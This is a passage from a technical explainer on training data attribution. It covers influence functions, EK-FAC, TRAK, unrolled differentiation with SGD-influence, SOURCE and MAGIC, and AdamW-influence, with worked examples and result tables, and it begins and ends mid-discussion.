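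They then define a different response, which the formula matches apart from the last two errors. Let $\theta^s$ be the finished parameters. The proximal Bregman response function gives the parameters that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j B_j(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{w_i}{n}\,\ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

$B_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs on example $j$ have moved from those of the finished model. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared distance between the two outputs. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the finished model, the second raises the loss on example $i$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Since $\theta^s$ minimizes this objective when $w_i = 0$, implicit differentiation works even if training stopped early. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points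 out that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is then an exact derivative.

Influence functions describe how a finished model would change if someone made it worse on one example while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. In the mean example, with no damping, this gives the same answer as removal, because the objective is lowest at 2 when $w_i = 1$. In a deep network, the two can differ greatly. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks that recognize handwritten digits. They used the Pearson correlation to compare the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with the results of three procedures.

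| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, most of the correlations in the two retraining columns are indistinguishable from zero. The effects of single examples are also small compared with the noise in training, so even a good method might have done badly. But the agreement with the proximal response is clear. In most of the neural networks tested, the linear approximation and the inexact inverse caused errors at most a tenth as large as those from the other three differences. The error from the linear approximation rose sharply when more examples were removed.

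Bae and colleagues consider the extra training a nuisance and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining to the extent that they leave it out. This is a fair point about retraining that continues from the finished model, but it doesn't apply to setting a downweight to 1 and repeating the original run, because the number of steps stays the same.

### Approximating the inverse with EK-FAC

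The Gauss–Newton matrix has one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store. But the formula uses only the product $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\varphi$, a single vector for each measurement. The dot product of this vector with a training example's gradient, divided by $n$, is the estimated derivative for that example.

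An older method, LiSSA, finds this vector by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly, using small batches of data. It often needs thousands of corrections, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which gives $G$ a structure that is easy to invert:

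1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring any curvature that involves two layers at once.
2. Run the model on training data and sample labels from its own predictions. For each layer, record the inputs and the gradients at the outputs.
3. Compute one matrix $A$ of average products between pairs of inputs, and another, $S$, of average products between pairs of output gradients. Approximate the layer's part of $G$ by the Kronecker product of $A$ and $S$, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. This assumes that the inputs are independent of the output gradients.
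4. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Combined in pairs, they give a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's parameters.
5. Measure the curvature along each direction as the average squared gradient in that direction, which is more accurate than multiplying the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$.
6. Express $\nabla\varphi$ in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and convert the result back.

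A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about a million parameters, so its part of $G$ has about a trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ have only about a million entries each, and are computed once and reused for every measurement.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In tests on smaller models, it matched the proximal response about as well as LiSSA did and was much faster. Calculating the gradients of the training texts then took the most computation. To reduce it, the researchers selected training texts that shared distinctive words with the query text, and they used each gradient for dozens of queries at once.

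They analysed only the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also didn't test whether the proximal response describes what retraining would do. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations of a model during training.

### TRAK and averaging over models

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, reduces a neural network to a logistic regression. The measurement is the log-odds of the correct label, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. The method has five steps:

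1. Approximate the log-odds as a linear function of the parameters near the finished model. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input for each example is the gradient of that example's log-odds.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand. Dot products between gradients stay about the same.
3. Apply a simplified version of the Newton formula for logistic regression to these short gradients.
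4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest to zero.

Let $g$ be the short gradient for the test example, and $g_i$ the one for training example $i$. With one model, the predicted change from removing example $i$ is

$$-\,g^\top\Big(\sum_j g_j g_j^\top\Big)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i).$$

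The factor $1-p_i$ makes the effect small for examples the model already predicts with confidence. The full Newton formula also divides by one minus the example's share of the curvature. Park and colleagues left out this division because they found it made little difference, so their formula is close to an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix.

Averaging over several models reduces the effect of the seed, which is noise because TRAK's target is the average output over training runs. Training each model on a random subset also handles duplicated examples better, such as the two identical pictures discussed earlier. TRAK therefore works best with several finished models, although one can use checkpoints from a single run instead to save training time.

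On CIFAR-10 and a question-answering task, TRAK could match the LDS of datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. But its simplifications may distort the size of its predictions. Park and colleagues choose the amount of shrinkage in the last step to maximize the LDS, which measures only ranking.

### A more accurate inverse

EK-FAC is fast, but extra computing time can't make it more accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the first step of an iterative method, ASTRA. Each later step multiplies the current answer by the actual damped Gauss–Newton matrix, estimated from a batch of data, and compares the result with $\nabla\varphi$. EK-FAC then converts the difference into a correction. This is like dividing −6 by 3 when you can only divide by 4. The first answer is −1.5. Multiplying it by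 3 gives −4.5, which is −1.5 short of −6. Dividing that remainder by 4 gives a correction of −0.375, so the second answer is −1.875. The third is about −1.97, closer still to the exact answer of −2.

The tests of ASTRA covered seven combinations of dataset and network. Each used models trained on 100 random halves of the data, with 10 to 100 seeds per half. With one model, ASTRA's influence functions had an LDS of around 0.5 in many of these settings. Averaging over several models often gave around 0.6. The improvement over EK-FAC was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. EK-FAC needs two further assumptions for convolutional layers, which probably explains its low score. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

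These results seem to conflict with the 2022 finding that an inexact inverse causes little of the error. One likely reason is that Bae and colleagues measured distances between individual models, which may differ greatly because they ended in different minima. Averaging over many seeds removes much of that variation, so errors in the inverse matter more. The 2022 experiments also used LiSSA, which doesn't make EK-FAC's assumptions about the structure of the matrix.

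Low-curvature directions matter, since the LDS fell when Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature part of the solution. Ordinary iterative methods reach the low-curvature part last, and stopping them after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ acts like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. On FashionMNIST the best step size was 0.1, so stopping after 200 iterations would add damping of 0.05, about ten times the intended 0.0052. Stopping too early may therefore explain some of the poor results reported for influence functions. Even a perfect inverse would leave out the order of the data and the path of the training run, which MAGIC includes by differentiating through training.

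## How is one training run differentiated with respect to its data weights?

A training run is a long sequence of small steps. Each step is a formula with known derivatives, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the final output with respect to every data weight. Researchers call this unrolling. Unlike the influence function formula, it doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

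### Skipping an example and following the effect

Hara and colleagues developed an early version for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of examples. They compare the actual run with one that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but with one chosen example removed wherever it appears. They call the difference in the parameters the example's SGD-influence.

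It is easiest to start with a single update. Suppose example $j$ is in the batch at step $t$, the batch has $b$ examples, and the learning rate is $\eta$. Leaving the example out of this update moves the parameters by

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t).$$

From then on, both runs use the same examples, but their parameters differ slightly, so their gradients differ too. The difference between the gradients is roughly the Hessian times the difference between the parameters. Each later step therefore multiplies the difference by $I-\eta H_s$, where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $s$. After the last step, $T-1$, the difference is

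$$(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\,\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t).$$

With a small enough learning rate, later training shrinks the difference in directions where the loss curves upwards and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards. In the two-step run on the numbers 2 and 4, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later step halves the difference. Skipping the 2 moves the parameter by $0.5\times(0-2)=-1$, and the next step halves this to −0.5. Skipping the 4 moves it by $0.5\times(1-4)=-1.5$, and no later step shrinks this.

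Most runs make several passes, or epochs, through the data, so the example appears more than once. Hara and colleagues calculate the effect of skipping each appearance separately and add up the results. For plain SGD, this sum is exactly the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the downweight $w_j$.

The sum can still differ from the effect of full removal. If the two-step run goes through its data twice, the parameter moves from 0 to 1, 2.5, 2.25 and finally 3.125. Skipping only the first appearance of the 2 lowers the final value by 0.125, while skipping only the second raises it by 0.125, because the parameter is at 2.5 by then and the step towards 2 pulls it down. These effects cancel, so the derivative is zero. But skipping both lowers the final value by 0.125, because without the first appearance the parameter is exactly 2 when the second one comes, so the second has no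 effect.

### Going backward instead

Following every example forward would take a separate calculation for each one. If there is only one measurement $\varphi$, it is much cheaper to go backward. Hara and colleagues save the parameters at every step of training. They then start from $v = \nabla\varphi(\theta_T)$, which records how sensitive the measurement is to each final parameter, and retrace the run in reverse. At each step they do two things:

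1. For each example in the batch, take the dot product of $v$ with $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t)$ and add it to that example's total.
2. Replace $v$ with $(I-\eta H_t)v$, so that it records how sensitive the measurement is to the parameters before this step.

At the end, the totals are the derivatives for all the training examples. The calculation never needs the whole Hessian, because differentiating the dot product of the batch gradient with $v$ gives $H_t v$.

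To test this, they used samples of 200 training examples, small enough to retrain without each example in turn. For logistic regression on three datasets, Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated and true effects was between 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For neural networks with two layers of eight units, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. Since the estimates are exact derivatives, the remaining errors come from the curvature of the response.

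Saving the parameters at every step soon takes too much storage, so for larger image classifiers, Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last of 20 epochs. Removing the images that this shortcut identified as harmful improved the classifier about as much as removing those identified by the full method. But in the main version of this test, they trained normally for 19 epochs and left the images out only in the last one, which favors the shortcut. If an example's main effect came early in training, the shortcut would miss it.

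### SOURCE: approximating the run from a few checkpoints

In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling of a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, avoids saving every step by dividing the run into a few segments, often three. Within each segment, it assumes the average gradient and Hessian stay constant, and estimates them from a few saved checkpoints.

If a segment has $K$ steps and an average Hessian $\bar H$, the product of its $K$ factors is approximately $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$. For example, take 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. In a direction with curvature 1, less than 1% of an earlier difference survives the segment. With curvature 0.01, 95% survives. The example's own appearances in the segment contribute about

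$$\frac{1}{n}\left(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\right)\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g_j,$$

where $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient of its loss during the segment. SOURCE multiplies this by the exponential factor of each later segment and adds up the results. With only one segment, the formula is close to a damped influence function.

SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over different batch orders, with the starting parameters fixed, so it doesn't use the example's exact position in the run. In the two-step example, it would predict the same effect whether the 2 came first or second.

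Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on eight tasks by removing random halves of the data. With one trained model, it had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and two other methods on every task. With scores averaged over ten models, it came first on all tasks but CIFAR-10. Its advantage was largest when training had stopped early or had used two datasets in succession. The two-stage tests involved tracing the final model's behavior to the first dataset, and influence functions cannot separate the stages.

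### REPLAY: the exact backward pass

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made exact unrolling practical for much larger models. It defines a metagradient as the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as a learning rate or the pixels of a training image. Here the choice is the list of data weights, so the metagradient is the influence function of the actual training run.

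Their algorithm, REPLAY, works for any training procedure made of differentiable steps. Write $s_t$ for the state before step $t$, which includes everything the next step needs. For Adam, that means the parameters and both running averages. If $h_t$ is the formula for the step, then $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. REPLAY goes through these steps:

1. Train the model, saving only some of the states.
2. Calculate $v$, the derivative of the measurement with respect to the final state.
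3. Go back one step and load the state before it. If that state is missing, rebuild it by repeating the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint.
4. Differentiate $h_t(s_t,w)\cdot v$ with respect to the weights, holding $v$ fixed, and add the result to the running total.
5. Differentiate the same product with respect to the state. The result replaces $v$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the start of the run. The total is then $\nabla f(0)$.

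In the two-step run, the state is just the parameter $\theta$, and the measurement is its final value, so $v$ starts at 1. The formula for a step towards the number $x$ is

$$h(\theta,w) = \theta-(1-w)\times0.5\,(\theta-x).$$

At $w=0$, its derivative with respect to the weight is $0.5(\theta-x)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 0.5.

| Going backward | $\theta$ before the step | $v$ after the step | Derivative of the step by its weight | Contribution | $v$ before the step |
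|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, towards 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 1, towards 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The contributions are the two derivatives found earlier, −1.5 for the 4 and −0.5 for the 2. The last $v$, 0.25, is the sensitivity of the result to the starting parameter.

### Rebuilding the missing states

For a model with a billion parameters trained with Adam, one state contains three billion numbers, or about 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. Saving the state at each of 1,000 steps would take 12 terabytes. Differentiation also requires the states in the reverse of the order in which training produces them. Saving every second state would require repeating only half of the steps, but it would still take six terabytes.

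REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first pass saves every hundredth state. To go back through the last hundred steps, REPLAY repeats them from state 900 and saves every tenth state. It then repeats the last ten steps from state 990 and saves every state. After differentiating those ten steps, it deletes their states and rebuilds the states for the ten steps before them.

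This keeps about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000 and runs about 3,000 forward steps in total. If each level divides its part of the run into $k$ pieces, a run of $T$ steps needs storage for about $k\log_k T$ states and about $T\log_k T$ forward steps. A smaller $k$ generally saves storage but requires more computation. Rebuilding only works if repeating a step gives exactly the same result, so the order of the data and all other random choices must be fixed.

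The backward steps take a lot of computation too. An ordinary training step already calculates a gradient, and REPLAY has to differentiate that calculation. Engstrom and colleagues say this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. It also can't use some of the specialized software that speeds up normal training.

Including the optimizer in the derivative can matter even over a single step. With one step of SGD, the derivative with respect to an example's weight is the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient with the gradient of the measurement. Adam adds further terms. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) used these derivatives to train a generator of training text, and the method worked with Adam's derivatives but not with SGD's.

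### Smooth training

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses REPLAY to calculate $\nabla f(0)$ for the first-order prediction. But even an exact derivative can give a very poor prediction. The function $0.001\sin(1000w)$ has a slope of 1 at $w=0$, so its tangent predicts a rise of 1 by $w=1$, but the actual rise is less than 0.001. The prediction is useful only if the response is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in a weight should then roughly double its effect on the output.

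Standard training often isn't smooth. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training procedures, the derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They therefore devised a test for smoothness that takes three training runs and no metagradients. The runs use the original settings, a small change to them, and twice that change. The test checks whether each parameter moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and the score is an average weighted by how far each parameter moved between the first and third runs, so a perfectly consistent response scores 1. If one parameter goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.5 across the three runs and another goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.1, the score is $(0.5-0.1)/0.6=0.67$.

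They tried different versions of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, changing the pixels of 1,000 training images. Several changes to the network made training smoother:

- making the layers wider
- placing batch normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer, before each nonlinear function instead of after it
- scaling down the network's final output

They also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring values, with average pooling. With max pooling, a small change can switch which value the network passes on, and the derivative then jumps.

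For Adam, adding a small constant inside the square root that it divides by keeps the slope of that root from becoming too large. The slope of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which is very large when the average squared gradient $v$ is close to zero. At $v=10^{-12}$ the slope is 500,000. Adding $10^{-6}$, the value used for Gemma-2B in the MAGIC experiments, limits it to 500. Learning rates that were much too high or too low also made training less smooth.

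Making training smooth seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In one experiment, a smooth version of CIFAR-10 training reached 92.4% accuracy and a standard version reached 92.8%. But the modifications must be made before training starts. If a developer has already trained a model with a non-smooth procedure, retraining it smoothly produces a different model, and MAGIC's predictions apply to the new model.

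### How well MAGIC predicts removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models:

- **ResNet-9**, trained from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They predicted the loss on 50 test images.
- **GPT-2**, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia. They predicted the loss on 50 other passages.
- **Gemma-2B**, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 instructions with answers. They used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and predicted the loss on 32 exam questions.

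MAGIC was tested by setting the weights of random sets of training examples to zero, retraining with all random choices fixed, and calculating the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while the other two methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute terms, while those from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

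The gap is this large partly because the test was about one particular model, while TRAK aims to predict the average over training runs. But MAGIC's scores are also high in absolute terms, which shows that the effects of removing data can be highly predictable even for a single run.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed, because the model's actual response moves further from the tangent that MAGIC uses to approximate it. Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC "in some sense optimal among linear predictors". This is reasonable for small deletions, but for large ones a different linear function might do better, such as one fitted to models retrained with that much data removed.

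In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC again on somewhat different models. They trained a ResNet-9 for 2,000 steps, compared with about 600 in the original experiment, and fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each deletion size, they retrained on 300 random subsets, measured 500 outputs, and averaged the results over several seeds.

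| Model and data | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Language model, TinyStories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The language model's score is no lower at 5% than at 1%, so its response must be almost linear over that range. One likely reason is that fine-tuning took only 256 steps with a very low learning rate, so the parameters didn't move far. The image classifier started from random parameters, took more steps and used a much higher learning rate. Longer runs can cause much larger errors.

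### The cost of each output

Each measurement needs its own backward pass, which takes as much computation as 3 to 5 training runs. For ResNet-9, this is about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The average loss on a whole test set counts as a single measurement, so it needs only one pass.

MAGIC's computation becomes a problem when someone wants to explain many outputs separately. Explaining 500 outputs takes 500 backward passes, equivalent to 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one CIFAR-10 output, but their running time hardly grows with the number of outputs, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs.

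### Measuring combinations of outputs

Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by measuring several outputs at once. They arrange the derivatives in a matrix $Y$ with one row per output and one column per training example. MAGIC calculates one row with each replay, their term for one backward pass of REPLAY. Because the backward pass is linear in its starting vector $v$, one replay can calculate any weighted sum of the rows. For example, if $v$ is the gradient of the first output plus twice the gradient of the second, the result is the first row plus twice the second.

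This saves work if the rows resemble each other. In the two-step run, the final value of $\theta$ has the row (−0.5, −1.5). The loss on a test number of 5 has a slope of $2.5-5=-2.5$ at the end of training, so its row is −2.5 times that one, or (1.25, 3.75). With only one parameter, every output's row is a multiple of every other, and one replay is enough for all of them. In a network with millions of parameters, the rows need not be multiples of each other, but they may still overlap.

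After a few replays, each output's estimate is the combination of measured vectors that comes closest to its true row. Computing it requires the dot product of each true row with each measured vector, but the true rows are unknown. Chen and colleagues get these products from one additional forward pass per replay. The pass changes all the data weights slightly, in proportion to the measured vector, and tracks the effect on the final parameters. The dot product of that effect with each output's gradient equals the dot product of that output's true row with the measured vector.

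### Why recovery and prediction need different combinations

The best combinations to measure depend on the goal, such as recovering the matrix with the smallest total squared error or getting the highest average LDS. Suppose two outputs have the rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), and we have enough computing time for only one replay.

Measuring only the first output recovers its row exactly but gives (0, 0) as the estimate for the second. The error is only 1% of the size of the matrix, but the second estimate is useless for prediction. Dividing the first output by 100 before adding the second gives the measured vector (1, 1) instead. The multiples of this vector closest to the true rows are (50, 50) and (0.5, 0.5). The error rises to 71%, but each estimate keeps 71% of the length of its true row.

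Chen and colleagues show that an output's LDS roughly equals the share of its row's length that the estimate keeps, provided that MAGIC's own predictions are accurate and the derivatives in each row average close to zero. Measuring the first output alone would therefore give an average LDS of about 0.5, while measuring the scaled combination would give about 0.71. Unlike the total squared error, which depends mostly on the longest rows, the average LDS counts every output equally.

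Row lengths vary enormously. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the longest row was hundreds of millions of times as long as the shortest, and the longest quarter of the rows accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squared lengths. On TinyStories, the longest quarter accounted for 77%.

The ideal combinations depend on the unknown matrix, so Chen and colleagues choose them using the gradients of the outputs at the finished model. They propose two methods:

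- **MAGE** aims to recover the matrix. It calculates the dot products between all pairs of output gradients and measures the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix in order. These are the combinations that capture the most total squared gradient.
- **SPELL** aims to predict removals. It begins like MAGE, for at least ten replays. After that, it estimates each row's length from the measurements so far and divides by it, so that outputs with short rows count as much as the others. It also removes what earlier replays have already covered. A lower limit on the estimated lengths prevents one badly underestimated row from dominating the next measurement.

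### Results for 500 outputs

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with random combinations and with measuring the first 50 or 100 outputs one at a time. Relative error is the size of the error in the matrix divided by the size of the matrix. The LDS figures are for removing 1% of the training data.

| Replays | Method | CIFAR-10: relative error | CIFAR-10: LDS | TinyStories: relative error | TinyStories: LDS |
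|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 50 | Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 50 | First 50 outputs | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 100 | First 100 outputs | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
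| 500 | MAGIC | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

MAGE is designed to recover the matrix and SPELL to predict the effect of removals, and each does best at its own goal. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE recovers the matrix with an error of only 16%, but it predicts removals slightly less well than random combinations do. SPELL has a higher LDS, though its matrix is much less accurate. When 5% of the data are removed, SPELL's LDS on CIFAR-10 is 0.27 with 50 replays and 0.37 with 100. On TinyStories, it is 0.39 with 50 replays and 0.55 with 100.

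SPELL is much less accurate than MAGIC, reaching about half its LDS with a fifth of the replays. A better way of choosing combinations could close only a small part of the gap. When Chen and colleagues chose combinations with full knowledge of the matrix, after scaling every row to the same length, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.39 with 50 replays and 0.52 with 100. The rows evidently differ too much for so few measurements to describe them all.

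MAGE may still be the better choice for the outputs most sensitive to the training data. In a larger CIFAR-10 test, with 1,000 outputs and 500 replays, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on the quarter of outputs with the longest rows, the same as MAGIC, while SPELL scored 0.76. On the quarter with the shortest rows, MAGE scored 0.35 and SPELL 0.59. The lengths of the output gradients ranked the rows by length almost perfectly in both experiments, so one can estimate which outputs have long rows before running any replays.

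Someone who needs accurate predictions about a few particular outputs is better off using a separate replay for each, which recovers their rows exactly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the first 100 outputs would then score about 0.91, as with MAGIC, so the overall average of 0.34 implies that the other 400 would score only about 0.2.

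## When do run-specific derivatives stop predicting removal?

In training runs of a few hundred steps, MAGIC's derivatives predict the effects of removing training examples almost perfectly. They can become useless when a run is longer or the learning rate is higher. Two papers from 2026 look for the point where this happens. Deng and colleagues measured the errors of related methods in very short runs, and *MathaMAGICal*, by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, applied MAGIC to small language models trained from scratch.

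### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues leave one example out of a single update and record how the loss on a validation example changes by the end of the run. They sort the errors in predicting this change by cause:

- Config-level errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, for example because it assumes a different optimizer.
- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations, above all from treating a curved response as a straight line.
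- System-level errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat a calculation exactly. They affect retraining too, so a better attribution method can't remove them. In these experiments they were small.

### Following a disturbance through AdamW

The largest config-level error came from the optimizer. Methods such as SGD-influence assume plain SGD, but developers train most large models with AdamW. For a batch gradient $g_t$, AdamW updates two running averages and then takes a step:

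$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}),$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\delta}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Here $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant.

Suppose the first batch contains two examples whose gradients for some parameter are 3 and 1, and the batch gradient is their sum. Then $\hat m$ is 4 and $\hat v$ is 16, so the gradient part of the step has length $\eta\times4/4=\eta$. Without the second example, the length is $\eta\times3/3$, which is also $\eta$. Under plain SGD, the removal would have shortened the step by a quarter. The removal still changes the averages, which affects later steps. If the next gradient is 4 in both cases, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$,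 the second step is about 0.6% shorter after the removal.

Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, accounts for this by applying the downweight to the example's gradient $g_z$ before the optimizer uses it. The batch gradient becomes $g_t - w g_z$, and differentiating the averages at $w=0$ gives

$$\dot m_t = -(1-\beta_1)\,g_z, \qquad \dot v_t = -2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t g_z,$$

where the dots mark derivatives with respect to $w$. The method then follows the disturbance through the rest of the run:

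1. Multiply the disturbance in the parameters by the batch's Hessian, which gives the change in the next gradient.
2. Add this change to the disturbances in $m$ and $v$, which also keep a share $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$ of what they had before.
3. Calculate how the changed averages alter the next step, and update the disturbance in the parameters.

Tracking the averages as well as the parameters takes about three times as much computation as SGD-influence. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

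| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

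The gain comes from matching the influence method to the optimizer used in training. When Deng and colleagues trained the multilayer perceptron with SGD instead, at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored 0.05.

### Learning rate and remaining steps

Even when the derivative matches the optimizer, its predictions have large errors at high learning rates. For the multilayer perceptron, AdamW-influence's correlation falls from 0.95 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 0.04 at 0.01. Accuracy also depends on how many training steps remain. Among examples in the same batch, the predicted ranking was almost perfect near the end of the run at all three learning rates tested, but worse for earlier batches.

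In the GPT-2 results, lengthening the run lowered the correlation much more at the higher learning rate. Doubling the number of training passages from 512 to 1,024 lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation dropped from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001.

At every step, the straight-line approximation leaves out a remainder. For parameter $i$, its size is roughly

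$$\eta_t\left(\frac{a^2}{s_i}+\frac{b_i^2}{s_i^2}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the length of the disturbance in the parameters, $b_i$ is the resulting change in the gradient for parameter $i$, and $s_i$ is that parameter's value of $\sqrt{\hat v}$. The first term arises because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move, and the second because Adam divides by $s_i$. Both terms grow with the square of the disturbance, so doubling the disturbance quadruples the remainder but only doubles the predicted effect. The remainders accumulate until the end of the run.

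Without retraining, adding up these remainders helps identify which scores to distrust. In two small networks, the sums had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the scores' actual errors across 4,992 training examples.

Deng and colleagues also used the scores to choose data during training, by predicting each candidate's effect $K$ steps ahead. Of the four values they tried, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but gives the error more steps to grow.

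These correlations don't limit how accurate exact derivatives can be. They all come from runs of fewer than 100 steps, and MAGIC stayed accurate over several hundred. AdamW-influence replaces the Hessian with averages of products of gradients, and for the larger models it tracks only a random selection of parameters. Some of its error must come from these approximations. Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC.

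### How an exact derivative can mislead

Even when computed exactly, a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Early in training, one example moves $\theta$ from 0 by +0.02 and another moves it by −0.01, leaving it at 0.01. Every later step follows the gradient of this loss with a learning rate of 0.5. If we remove the first example, $\theta$ starts these later steps at −0.01 and moves toward −1 instead of 1.

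| Later steps | $\theta$ with the example | $\theta$ without it | Actual change | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.53 | −0.53 | −1.06 | −0.88 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

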